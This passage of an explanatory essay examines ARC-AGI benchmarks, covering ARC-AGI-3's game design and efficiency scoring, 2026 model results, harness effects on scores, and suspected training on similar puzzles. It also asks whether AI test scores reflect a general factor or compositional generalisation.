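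The first successful programs used simple recombination. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying chains of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. This search quickly becomes too large, since 100 operations can form 100 million chains of four, and it fails when a puzzle needs an operation that nobody wrote. Language models that answered immediately also did badly. Scores rose once systems did more computation on each puzzle. Some trained briefly on the puzzle's examples, which reached 53.5% in 2024, and others, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoned at length.

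Both sets are now nearly solved. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests.

A high score on these puzzles doesn't require general ability, though. Cognizant's researchers trained a transformer with only 75 million weights solely on ARC puzzles. It can't read a sentence, but it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles with two attempts at each. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved about 17%. One would expect that drop from a network that had learned many single rules but was poor at chaining them, although the newer puzzles are harder in other ways too.

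### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64×64 grid of cells and can press a few keys, click a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go", so players have to find out how each game works by trying things.

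The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic interaction. Later levels are meant to be hard because they require the player to combine ideas from earlier ones. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unknown environments by writing programs, similarly describes the levels as recombining the game's mechanics into increasingly hard puzzles. The test therefore measures compositional generalisation, but unusually, the player learned the components only minutes before.

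The designers also had to make sure that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This check has much the same purpose as Pruthi and colleagues' equivalence classes, which is to stop an old problem from counting as new just because it looks different.

Twenty-five of the games are public. The private games, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for competitions, are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they encountered it.

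The score compares the number of actions an AI takes on a level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores 1% for that level. But testers stop a run at five times the median human count, so they would probably have ended this one long before then. Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error, because an AI that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%.

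Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level, and an AI takes 20, 20, 25 and 40 actions on the first four and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 100%, 64%, 25% and 0%, and its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 1.92 + 1)/15, or about 39%.

The scoring rules have changed slightly since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original baseline as the second-best of ten players, with no level earning more than 100%. By late April, the baseline was the upper-median player among those who completed the level, and the ratio $h/a$ could reach 1.15, so efficient play on one level can offset inefficient play on another.

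A score of 100% therefore means matching a fairly good human player on every level, which most people don't do. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The score ignores how long an AI thinks between actions and how much that costs. It measures how sparingly a system uses evidence, which is only one kind of efficiency.

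### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows how some of the leading models did on the 55 private games for commercial models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes between a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model selects, and a provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations. The November figures for the standard harness come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results.

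| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In March, Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any leading model. We can learn about recombination from the failures of that period because each run leaves a record of every action and, usually, of the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

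The most common failure was to notice individual effects without combining them into a working model of the game. In the game cd82, the player has to reproduce a pattern by turning a container and dipping it in paint. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth action and the key that dipped it by its sixth. It never worked out that it should combine the two by turning the container to match the target and then dipping it.

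Success on an early level could reinforce a wrong theory of the game. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The error did no harm there, but the second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus kept clicking on the targets, as its theory suggested, and never recovered. GPT-5.5 had nearly the opposite problem in ar25, a game about mirrored movement. It mentioned the mirror effect but never settled on it, and kept switching between other interpretations, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

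Some of these failures may have come from forgetting rather than an inability to combine. The harness of the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so a model that had worked out what two keys did might have had to work it out again before it could use them together. The analysis can't separate the two explanations. GPT-5.5's recorded thoughts also came from a special mode that prompted it to describe its reasoning more explicitly.

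By July the best model was Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize hadn't seen a model do before. In September, GPT-6 Astra went further. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning its actions. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

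It is easy to see why symbols would help. Suppose that an object in column $x$ has a mirror image in column $x'$, and the mirror is in column $m$. Then

$$x' = 2m - x$$

With the mirror in column 30, an object in column 10 has its image in column 50. If a later level lets the player move the mirror to column 32, the same equation puts the image in column 54. A player who knows the equation only has to change one number, while a player who had only learned where images appeared on the first level would have to start again. The second level of ar25 does introduce a movable mirror. Opus 4.7 discovered this on about its 227th action, but then turned to imagined rules about punching holes.

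Without being told to, Opus 5 and Astra applied reflection equations to games they had never seen. These equations are in school textbooks, so neither model had to invent any mathematics. This is still a demanding kind of compositional generalisation, because the model has to find which of its many components are relevant. But nobody has tested whether the notation caused the high scores. A model could play well for some other reason and write tidy rules as a by-product.

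### How much the harness contributes

OpenAI's engineers found the forgetting problem when they looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that the harness, besides discarding the model's reasoning, deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. The engineers switched on two ordinary settings of OpenAI's programming interface, one that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material before it is lost. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. (Its official 7.8% is from the harder private games.)

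The same weights can thus earn very different scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports in September compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from the provider adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, both from the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

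Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when testers set its reasoning effort to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. So the benefit probably doesn't come only from preserving long chains of private thought, and a fuller record of what has happened in the game may be nearly as valuable. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the standard run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, because a model that retains information about a game needs fewer actions and less text to play it.

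The adapter contains nothing about the games, so it shouldn't be credited with solving them. It preserves intermediate results, which small transformers also needed to chain lookup tables, and which models fine-tuned on invented facts needed to link two of those facts. The model already had the components and the tendency to combine them. But the composition takes hundreds of steps, and the model can't complete it if the results of the early steps are lost.

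An earlier harness, which researchers at Duke University built by hand while looking at three of the public games, contributed far more of its own. ARC Prize then tried it on the others. In a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In BP35, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that hand-made strategies don't carry over from seen games to unseen ones, and The Decoder described TR87 as a known game. Yet TR87 was not among the three games the harness was built for. The result is better evidence that a hand-made strategy can suit some new games very well and others not at all, and that nobody knows in advance which games it will suit.

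In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that companies report them along with the cost, but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. This rule seems sensible, though some cases will be hard to classify. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the foundation's 2026 paper prize with a method that gives a model a complete history of the game and lets it search that history with code. As in a Recursive Language Model, the history stays outside the prompt until the model retrieves it. The idea has obvious uses elsewhere, even if its first success was on the benchmark.

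### Whether the models had practised on similar games

Keeping games private stops models from memorising the answers, but a developer can still generate thousands of similar games and train on those. Chollet's definition would then require discounting the resulting score, because it counts practice in the denominator.

ARC Prize believes that this happened with the grid puzzles, intentionally or not. During a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and to 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model's training data must have included a lot of ARC material. This alone doesn't show that the model had trained on such puzzles enough to make the test easy, but a model can invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on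 the successful reasoning. Repeating this process produces millions of examples.

Claude Opus 5 revived the suspicion, as it was the first Opus model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had scored 1.5% according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, so Opus 5's score was about 20 times higher. Anthropic didn't explain the improvement.

Guanghan Ning maintains Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games that developers are unlikely to have targeted. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 and a statistical tie with Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, Opus 5 scored 90.4% and Kimi K3 only 60.4%. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle built from common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in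 a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on data specific to the genre.

If that is right, Opus 5 had partly learned a set of likely game rules, which it recognised quickly but was no better at combining in unusual ways. KataGo had a similar problem with rings of stones, which it could handle in the forms it had practised against.

Greg Kamradt, one of the creators of ARC-AGI-3, gave several reasons for doubt. A puzzle with familiar mechanics doesn't test novelty, and doing worse on one strange game may be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. And Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Ning later agreed that the gains were broader than they first appeared, though much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

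The sizes of the two gains are also hard to compare because ARC-AGI-3 squares its efficiency ratio. A model that finishes the same levels with half as many actions quadruples its score. A 20-fold rise could come from a model that was about four and a half times as efficient, or from one that finished many more levels, and neither would necessarily produce a 20-fold rise on a test that is scored differently. The evidence from Witness therefore suggests that part of the improvement was specific to this kind of puzzle, but it can't establish how large that part was.

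Competition entries, which people build specifically for the benchmark, can score highly even though they run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24% the year before. According to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Chen's system also came second in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, 1.40 points behind. The contest uses different private games from those used to test commercial models, but a specialised system reached roughly the score that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved with the standard harness. Playing these games well is therefore evidence of general ability only if the player wasn't built or trained for them, and outsiders can't check this for a commercial model.

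ARC Prize itself declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI because, Knoop wrote, the foundation lacked the evidence. It plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. That would move the test from compositional to transformative generalisation. The organisers think current systems can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has stated it formally, citing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. But the line between applying known ideas and having new ones is hard to draw. Mathematicians had failed to prove that hypothesis since 1859, so a proof with no new ideas would be surprising.

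### Whether scores on different tests rise together

Any single test may turn out to be narrower than its designers intended. Psychologists also look for general ability by giving many tests to many people and checking whether the scores correlate. Charles Spearman did this early in the twentieth century and found that people who did well on one test usually did well on the others, a pattern called the positive manifold. He attributed it to a single underlying quantity, the general factor, or g.

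Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, applied the same analysis to AI systems. It starts with a table that has a row for each system and a column for each task. For every pair of tasks $a$ and $b$, one calculates the correlation $\rho_{a,b}$, which is 1 if the scores rise exactly in step and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. With $N$ tasks, the average correlation is

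$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{a>b} \rho_{a,b}$$

Three tasks make three pairs. If the correlations between scores in each pair are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, and a system that does better than other systems on one task will tend to do better on the other two.

This number describes a group of systems, not any single system. Hernández-Orallo also distinguishes generality from ability. A system that fails every task performs as evenly as one that passes every task, so evenness alone doesn't make a system capable.

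Spearman noticed that the general factor seemed to matter less for more able people. Test scores correlated at 0.78 on average in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal-ability group. One explanation was that hard problems require a mixture of specific skills. Hernández-Orallo looked for the same pattern in the programs that entered a 2015 video game competition and in simple artificial agents, and didn't find it in either. The data were too limited to show the reverse, that the general factor grows stronger as systems improve. All of these programs were much simpler than language models and had not learned from the same enormous body of text.

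ARC Prize's results give a small example with current models. The 19 models with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 rank in nearly the same order on each test, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. This is weaker evidence of a general factor than it looks. The same people designed both tests to measure related abilities. The models also span several months of rapid progress, and the published list doesn't include the harness used for each ARC-AGI-3 score.

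There are large exceptions even here. GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, by 92.5% to 90.4%, but only about a quarter as high on ARC-AGI-3. The connection is weaker between tests that have less in common. The Next Web reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on its broad Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced, although Astra's like-for-like score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra improved at long pieces of knowledge work but got worse at scientific programming, banking support and reasoning over long texts. If one general ability were behind all these scores, most of the others should have risen with such a large gain on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

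Even a perfect correlation between test scores wouldn't show that models recombine what they know. Suppose language models of three sizes learn to translate Portuguese and to answer chemistry questions from separate texts, and neither skill uses the other. The small model scores 20% on translation and 10% on chemistry, the medium one 50% and 40%, and the large one 80% and 70%. Both scores rise by 30 points with each increase in size, so the correlation between them is exactly 1.

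Training data can have the same effect. A company that can afford better mathematics problems usually pays for better code and puzzles too, and rival companies aim at the same well-known benchmarks. Ning expects progress on ARC-AGI-3 to resemble progress on coding tests, with developers improving their models first on the famous benchmark and then, as researchers add unusual cases, on a wider range of tasks. Models would then get better at many tests together because people had worked on each of them. Putting answers in the expected format, which accounted for most of the apparent gains in some of Lyu's comparisons, could also raise scores on dozens of unrelated tests.

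Recombination would also produce a general factor, even if no component were general. Suppose that two tests each depend equally on 10 independent skills, 6 of which they share. The correlation between the tests is then 6/10, or 0.6. If most pairs of tests overlap this much, the analysis will find a strong general factor, although each system is only a collection of narrow skills that many tasks reuse. This is close to the toolbox argument. But a correlation of 0.6 could equally come from differences in size, similar training data, or a mixture of these and shared skills, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

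An experimenter could choose between these explanations by holding the other causes fixed. One way is to compare models of the same size, trained on equally large collections of text, and see whether their scores still rise together. Another is to train a model on one kind of task and compare its scores on other kinds with those of a control group, as the GameSmith experiments did with games. A third is to disable part of the network and count how many abilities suffer, much as DeepMind tested AlphaGo without its value network. People outside the companies that make the leading models can't make the first comparison, because those companies rarely publish a model's size or the contents of its training data.
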